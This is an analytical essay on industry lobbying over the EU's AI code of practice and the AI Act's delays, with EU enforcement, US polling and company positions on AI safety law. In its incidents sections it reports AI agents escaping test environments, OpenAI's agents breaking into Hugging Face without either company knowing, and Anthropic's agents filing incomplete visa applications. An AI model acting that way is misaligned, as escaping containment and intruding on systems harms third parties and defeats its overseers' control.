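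The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, at first leaned towards drafting the code in private, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. After public and political pressure, it appointed 13 independent experts to write the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They started in September 2024, and about 1,000 people and organizations took part. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions and a survey on the first draft 354.

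### What changed between the drafts

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes its expert drafters' notes on who objected to the first draft and what they changed in response, which makes it unusually good evidence of influence. Developers objected to strict duties to bring in outside assessors, arguing that there were too few qualified assessors, that the work could be onerous and unnecessary, and that it might turn into official approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter duties than those in the first draft.

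The experts narrowed the duty because of these concerns, according to their note. Under the second draft, a developer needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself or could not show that its model was no riskier than models already on sale. It could reject the assessors' advice as long as it recorded the disagreement.

Some respondents also objected to having to estimate how much computing power a training run would use, but the experts kept that duty because they doubted that any company would start such an expensive run without an estimate. They dropped a requirement that a company's safety report match the one it used internally, after respondents warned that lawyers might start vetting staff research on systemic risks. That change made the code less demanding, but it may also have made companies more willing to look for problems.

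The table compares the second draft with the final code.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | The same, without discrimination |
| Outside evaluation before release | Only for risks that meet one of two conditions | Required unless the model is comparably safe to others or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts |
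| Deadline for incident reports | None beyond "without undue delay" | Fixed by type of incident, starting at two days |
| Keeping incident records | At least 12 months | At least five years |

The list of risks got shorter, but the duties on evaluation and reporting got stricter. This suggests that the companies influenced the drafting but did not control it.

The case for company influence is strongest on discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk. The third draft, published in March 2025, made that change. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, but not that the experts acted on their request.

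*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a dispute during the drafting over whether the code should concentrate on extreme dangers, such as loss of control, or give equal weight to fundamental rights. Participants who worried most about catastrophes therefore had their own reason to support the shorter list of risks that Google and Microsoft favored. The final code still directs companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, but its descriptions of the four specified risks hardly mention these rights.

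WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, complained that the code's third draft had weakened outside evaluation and gave companies too much room to exempt themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, agreed that the third draft's safeguards were much weaker than the first's, but found that it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves than the second had. Slaughter and May reported that technology trade groups still called the outside assessments "burdensome".

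The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), made outside evaluation the default. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that evaluators must also get adequate access, which can include a version of the model with few of its safeguards. Companies had won on this point in the Act itself, where negotiators removed the reference to independent experts, as Microsoft had asked, but they lost on it in the code. They had a reasonable legal argument that the code went further than the Act, but it did not persuade the drafters.

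One reason may be that companies cared more about copyright and used most of their influence on it. A nonprofit representative who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Between the second and third drafts, a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

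### Who had access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had far better access than anyone else to the experts who chaired the working groups. The AI Office invited developers to dedicated workshops with these experts. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organizations attended large online meetings where they had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or type comments. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when, according to one participant, organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

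Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the numbers, but a developer in a small workshop can explain a problem and answer follow-up questions in a way that one of several hundred people voting on questions cannot.

The Commission denied the complaint. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that no one had received "structural favouring", and reports his claim that all participants could engage through the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to accept, because the second draft lists workshops for providers as a separate part of the process. A better defense is that the Act treats the groups differently. It lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code, whereas civil society groups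 "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

The campaigners also complained to the Ombudsman about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) describes the commercial ties of two of them. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Their staff reportedly prepared meetings and summarized written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could hide an argument from them, but the campaigners did not show that this had happened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management the campaigners consulted, said such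 ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

Unequal access also does not prove that the text changed as a result. Google and Microsoft made their request about discrimination in papers they sent to member states, so the workshops may have had little to do with it. Researchers would need the minutes to establish that the workshops mattered, and the organizers reportedly never gave those to the other participants.

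### Signatures as leverage

The code was voluntary, which gave developers another kind of influence. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), by a former Commission director and a policy researcher, argues that officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it. This let companies demand changes by threatening not to sign. The paper also reports that, near the end of the drafting, the Commission showed the latest text only to a few leading American companies.

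Suppose following a strict code would cost a developer 8 units, following a lighter one would cost 4, and proving compliance without the code would cost 10. The developer would sign either version, but it can save 4 units by convincing the Commission that it will refuse the strict one. Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission should have called this bluff, because proving compliance without the code takes a lot of work and the Commission can make a code generally valid without any company's signature.

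Most large developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice fits the view that copyright was the harder issue for developers. Meta refused to sign, and the list includes no Chinese developer.

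Nemitz and Oueslati date Meta's refusal to February 2025, months before the final text existed. Corporate Europe Observatory instead describes a threat not to sign without significant changes. The day after the code's publication, Meta told reporters it was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. It announced its refusal later that month. Meta therefore carried out its threat, but the other large American developers signed a code that still required outside evaluation.

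### The campaign for a pause

Some companies also tried to postpone the Act. On July 3, 2025, a week before the Commission published the code, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They wanted it to cover both the duties for general-purpose models, due to begin in August 2025, and the rules for high-risk uses, most of which were due a year later. The Commission refused. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission would not delay enforcement "at this time" and that officials were already discussing a wider revision of the EU's digital laws.

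The Commission proposed that revision, the Digital Omnibus, on November 19, 2025. The part that amends the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rules | Original start | What the chief executives wanted | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | Two-year pause | No change |
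| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | Two-year pause | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Two-year pause | August 2, 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | No request | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

The chief executives asked for a 24-month delay and got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 for products and none for models. Their letter alone can't explain why the Commission delayed the rules for high-risk uses and products but not those for models.

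Others had been pressing for changes before the letter. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe's digital rules, including the AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models, were holding back innovation. But in a September 2025 speech, he said the code had made companies' responsibilities clearer, and he asked for a pause only in the high-risk rules. The omnibus matches the speech better than the report. If Draghi influenced the omnibus, he did so after most large developers had signed the code.

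National governments also focused on high-risk uses. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, complaining that common standards were missing. The day before the Commission presented its proposal, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Both governments had opposed legal duties for foundation models in 2023, but their request did not include a pause in those duties.

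The US government wanted to stop the other half of the Act. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that European rules could "kill" AI. Trump then threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. In late April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the code excessively burdensome and asking for a pause in implementing the Act. The letter came too late to explain the changes in the March draft, but the speech and the tariff threat came early enough that they could have influenced it. The final code still kept outside evaluation.

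The Commission's position changed during 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised in February that the code would not add "any extra burden", and in June she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were late. In July a Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause, but by November the Commission was proposing one. This may reflect a dispute between officials who wanted to protect the Act and colleagues concerned with competitiveness, as Allison's theory would suggest. But the same officials could have changed their minds as the standards were delayed further.

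Members of Parliament disagreed as well. In the spring of 2025, eight current and former members wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern" about the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on the omnibus, favored delaying the high-risk rules. By March 2026 a large majority supported a delay, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about what to attach to it.

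### Why high-risk uses got a delay and models did not

The official explanation for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline for technical standards. A company that makes hiring software, for example, can show that it complies with the Act by following those standards. Developers of general-purpose models could use the code of practice instead, which was published more than two months late but 23 days before their duties began.

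The Commission's proposal fits this explanation well. The high-risk rules would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. For regulated products, the wait would have been 12 months, with a final deadline of August 2028. Parliament and the Council then turned these deadlines into fixed start dates, so companies get the whole delay even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they mean that missing standards don't explain the full length of the delay.

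The delay in the standards is also not completely independent of industry, since company engineers sit on the committees that write them. The Ombudsman is examining how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when it develops AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Companies that want more time have little reason to hurry, though a committee's slow work isn't evidence that anyone delayed it on purpose.

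The number of regulated companies probably mattered too. The experts assumed in the second draft of the code that only a few developers would have models with systemic risk, and one office in Brussels can supervise that many. The high-risk rules apply to banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers in all 27 countries, and national authorities have to enforce most of them. Every government therefore had local companies asking for more time. This explanation and the one about standards predict the same result, so we can't tell from the omnibus which mattered more.

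The two lobbies' interests overlapped, although European manufacturers had more to lose from the high-risk rules and American developers from the rules on models. The July 2025 letter asked to delay both sets of rules, and one of its signatories, Mistral, is a model developer. Mistral joined the code soon afterwards. Once a developer has spent money complying with the code, it has less reason to want a delay that would mostly help competitors that have not signed.

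Fear of advanced models can't have been the reason the Commission did not propose delaying the general-purpose rules in November 2025. Anthropic announced the cyber abilities of its Mythos model months later, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face only in July 2026, when the omnibus was about to become law. Fear may, however, have discouraged lawmakers from adding a delay for models in the spring of 2026.

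American ownership could have led to either result, because European politicians lose few votes by regulating companies based in California, but the US government can retaliate on those companies' behalf. The Commission seems to have accepted that risk. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026), and a few weeks later it began enforcing the rules on models. If the US government had decided which rules Europe relaxed, the duties on models should have been relaxed first. Ownership is still a weaker explanation than the standards, since European developers such as Mistral have the same duties.

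Procedure also favored the rules for models, which would take effect unless the Commission, Parliament and the Council all acted to stop them. Without a new law by August 2, 2026, most of the high-risk rules would have applied, and this deadline gave lawmakers a chance to bargain for something in return for the delay. The ban on sexual images made without consent, which was not in the Commission's proposal, entered the law this way. It followed a public scandal over such images from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and in January 2026 the Commission had begun investigating Musk's platform X over them. As Culpepper would predict, lawmakers added a strict rule on an issue voters had noticed and granted a delay on issues fewer of them followed.

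### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor companies. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has set up a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

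In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two groups. The first group covered safety, security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says that the 30 companies were asked about safety and that some of them are Chinese. Mondaq's account is more detailed and explains why the office chose these companies.

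The recent escapes of AI agents from their test environments prompted at least some of the requests. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's summary of a report by the German technology outlet Heise. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a request for information doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October.

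Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has shown little interest in reopening the rules for models. In October, Virkkunen defended them as sufficient to deal with AI systems that escape control, since they cover a model's whole life cycle.

The omnibus's new ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes came into force on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of "nudification" apps. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027, so companies and campaigners can again try to influence how the ban's short legal text is applied.

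Campaigners are also challenging the Commission's choice of advisers. In *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, Transparency International EU calls on the Commission to cancel the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory says Snabe sits on many boards and owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into the appointment, which doesn't mean she has found a breach of the rules.

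The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Under the code, companies must find their own outside evaluators, but are exempt if they can't find any after reasonable efforts. A working public laboratory would make that exemption harder to claim and let officials check a developer's safety claims without relying on evaluators the developer had chosen.

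## Incidents, public opinion and disagreement among companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Further disclosures followed, including that Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Culpepper argues that business power falls as public attention rises. If so, these incidents should have led to stricter rules.

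### Polls before and after the attack

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down, or wanted the government to regulate it, long before the attack. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported polling that showed this, as did Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The table shows these results alongside later ones from The Straits Times, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

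| Date | Pollster | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov | 1,001 voters | 72% preferred to slow AI development |
| January 2026 | Fox News | 1,005 voters | About 60% said the use of AI was moving too fast |
| May 2026 | Fox News | 1,002 voters | 77% called regulation extremely or very urgent |
| September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults | 55% thought slowing AI would be a good thing |
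| September 2026 | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | 64% said AI was developing too fast |
| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | Registered voters | 62% thought AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future |

These polls asked different questions, so the rows don't show a trend. The think tank behind the 2023 poll favors a cautious approach to AI, which may have affected how it worded the questions.

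Comparing answers to the same question is safer. Reuters/Ipsos had also asked voters in August 2025 whether AI could get out of control, and Reuters reports that roughly the same share said yes then. The attack therefore seems to have had little effect on this belief, even though it should have affected this one most.

On another Reuters/Ipsos question, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August 2026 to 39 percent in September. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 4 points. Both polls came after the attack, so any real rise probably had a later cause, such as the warnings that AI researchers and executives gave in September.

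Incidents can still make people pay more attention to an issue without changing their opinion of it. In September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities in late October. AI mattered to many voters, as the exit polls confirmed, but other issues mattered more to them.

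The public also wants job protection, which frontier safety rules such as audits of companies' safety plans don't provide. About eight in ten adults think it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI. Respondents' support for strict workplace rules fell sharply if AI created jobs as well as eliminating them. A politician could therefore satisfy much of the demand for regulation with a jobs program, without regulating frontier models.

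The argument that the United States should stay ahead in AI appeals to many Americans, but most put safety first when pollsters make them choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want AI to slow down but also want the United States to develop it faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73 percent chose safe and responsible development and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

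Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trust Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither. This may help to explain why three years of public support for slowing AI had produced no federal safety law, since a party can't count on winning votes by acting and loses few to its rival by doing nothing.

### What Congress proposed and what took effect

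Some of the proposals Congress considered after the attack predated it. The FRONTIER Act's June draft already included audits and incident reports. The attack may have prompted Obernolte and Trahan to add emergency orders and a shorter reporting deadline in July, but they would have had three weeks at most to make those changes.

Other bills look more like a response to the attack. Crowell & Moring describe two proposals that would allow lawsuits over hacking by AI agents, one from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy and the other from Trahan. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. This fits a case in which agents broke into a company without their developer's knowledge. The frontier laws in California,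 New York and Illinois do little about liability, so the incidents seem to have widened the range of rules legislators were willing to propose.

The Senate came close to a bipartisan AI safety bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce one within a week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. California had dropped a similar duty of care when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. But the Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

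The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). A proposal this strict has little chance of becoming law under Trump, though it may make mandatory audits look moderate.

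None of these bills had become law by early December. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. The table lists what governments did instead after the attack.

| Action | Legal force |
|---|---|
| White House accord with six companies, September 2026 | Voluntary, with no stated consequences for breaking it |
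| House Democrats' request that five developers report safety incidents within 48 hours | None; it is a request |
| Governor Newsom's instruction to develop new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" | Binds state officials, not companies |
| EU AI Office's requests for information from developers | Binding, under a law that the EU adopted in 2024 |

Only the European action put a legal duty on developers, and the AI Office could act quickly because it already had the power. Legislators responding to an incident have to draft a bill, win a majority and possibly overcome a veto, and public attention may have moved on by then.

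Some of the delay in Congress has little to do with companies. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI. Republican Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Allison would expect such disputes over jurisdiction. Cruz also said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

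Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, did say publicly what had changed his mind. He said a warning from Anthropic executive Dario Amodei, rather than the attack, had convinced him that "we must slow down development". He was also running in a swing state where many voters distrusted AI, which gave him another reason to say it.

### Where the companies disagree

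In September, Amodei called for slower AI development, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could escape human control. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and international cooperation. Employees raised the same issue in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI also called for slowing down, according to Basu.

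OpenAI went further that month and called for mandatory national safety rules. The company had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but its main argument against SB 1047 was that the federal government should regulate frontier models, so it could support strict federal rules while still opposing state ones. The clearer change was that it now asked for the rules to be mandatory.

The table compares the positions of six companies. Most of them disagree with at least one of the others on every subject.

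| Company | Testing and audits | Liability, as proposed in SB 1047 | State laws and preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants outside evaluators inside companies | Thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Opposed preemption in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Tests models with the government by agreement; backed voluntary verification in California | Opposed the bill | Favors preemption |
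| Google | Its AI chief proposed expert reviews funded by industry | Opposed the bill unless amended | Favors preemption with light federal rules |
| Meta | Refused to sign the EU code, which requires outside evaluation | Opposed the bill | Favors preemption |
| xAI | Tests models with the government by agreement; Musk wants laboratories to review each other's models | Musk backed the bill | Sued over Colorado's AI law |
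| Andreessen Horowitz | Wants rules for harmful uses, not for models | Opposed the bill | Funds a super PAC that favors preemption |

Nvidia is harder to compare because it sells chips and has lobbied mostly on exports. Hindustan Times describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as opponents of regulation. Both men still signed the White House accord, so signing a voluntary text reveals little about a company's views.

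Companies' public statements don't always match their lobbying. Musk supported SB 1047, then reportedly urged Trump to cancel a voluntary testing order, and later expressed support for Amodei's position. At OpenAI, Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, had given millions to a super PAC that opposes state AI laws. A legislator asking what regulation OpenAI would accept could get different answers from its chief executive, president and lobbyists.

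These disagreements make it harder for the industry to block a rule, because a sponsor can point to at least one large developer that supports it, as Wiener did with Anthropic's letters on SB 1047. They also help opponents of regulation. If companies can't agree on what a safety law should require, a president who dislikes regulation can say that nobody knows what to do. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point in September, when he said he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution".

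Responding to Amodei's appeal, David Sacks said that companies worried about the pace of AI could slow down on their own, without asking Washington to slow their competitors. Johnson repeated this argument.

The reply does not account for the competitive losses of a company that slows down alone. For example, a month's pause might cost a developer $300 million if its rivals keep going but $50 million if they pause too. If the developer values the added safety at $100 million, it should refuse to pause alone but support a law that makes everyone pause. These positions are consistent, and no company can change the outcome alone. An agreement between rivals to slow down might also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has lobbied for protection for competitors that share information.

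Sacks's argument works better against measures that a company can reasonably take alone. Any developer could invite outside evaluators into its offices now, and it would lose much less by doing so than by pausing. A company that asks for a law requiring such evaluators but won't admit them until the law passes gives people good reason to doubt its motives.

### Whether rules protect the largest developers

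Some of Trump's allies, including venture capitalists, see the safety warnings as an attempt by dominant companies to lock in favorable rules. Stigler's theory explains how this could work. Many compliance costs don't grow with a company's sales, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. An audit program that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, 1 percent at one with $500 million and 5 percent at one with $100 million. Investors may then avoid the small company, leaving the large one with less competition.

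The compute and revenue thresholds in the state laws largely prevent this by sparing small developers. But once a small company's revenue grows past $500 million, it must meet all the heavier requirements, and older companies will have had years to build the staff and procedures for them. Training also tends to get cheaper, so more companies will pass the compute threshold unless lawmakers raise it. Rising prices and a growing market will gradually push more companies past the revenue threshold too.

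For a company with $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical audit program costs 1 percent of sales, which might delay a hire or a product but seems unlikely to threaten the company's survival. A shortage of qualified auditors could be a bigger obstacle. If the largest developers sign long contracts with the few firms that can evaluate frontier models, a newcomer may have to wait or pay more. The revenue threshold doesn't solve this problem, because a company needs its first auditor just after crossing it.

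The FRONTIER Act is more open to the charge because it would require audits from companies with only $50 million in revenue if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The same $5 million program would cost such a company 10 percent of its revenue, but would add only about 1.5 percent to its average AI spending of $333 million or more a year. A company that can raise that much money can probably pay an auditor. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could also still build a dangerous model.

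A slowdown could affect competition more than an audit could. If every developer has to stop at once, today's leaders stay ahead. If the pause applies only to the most capable models, companies further behind can catch up. Critics would therefore need to know which models Amodei's proposed slowdown covers, and for how long, to tell whether it would help Anthropic.

The companies' positions also fit the theory poorly. If SB 1047 mainly burdened smaller rivals, Google and Meta should have welcomed it, since they could absorb compliance costs more easily than almost any other company, but both opposed it. Anthropic, a much smaller company, came closer to supporting it. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many small companies, did oppose the bill, as the theory predicts, but it also owns stakes in businesses that would have to comply if they grew. A rule could still accidentally protect large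 companies that opposed it, so their opposition is better evidence about their motives than about the rule's effect.

### Endorsing what a company already does

Another criticism is that companies endorse only rules that require what they already do. Anthropic's support for SB 53 seems to be an example. The law mainly requires companies to publish a safety plan, and Anthropic had been applying its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for more than a year before it endorsed the bill.

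However, OpenAI had a similar policy and opposed the same bill. Already having such a policy may make a law easier to follow, but it doesn't guarantee a company's support. OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to its policy for preferring federal rules.

SB 53 also imposed duties beyond writing a plan, such as reporting serious incidents and the risks of models used only internally. Anthropic accepted both, though it had itself asked for the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Its cautiously favorable view of the amended SB 1047 is stronger evidence against the criticism, because that bill required outside audits.

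A law can be useful even when it copies existing practice, because a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever competitors get ahead. SB 53 requires the company to keep publishing a plan and following it, though the company still decides what the plan says.
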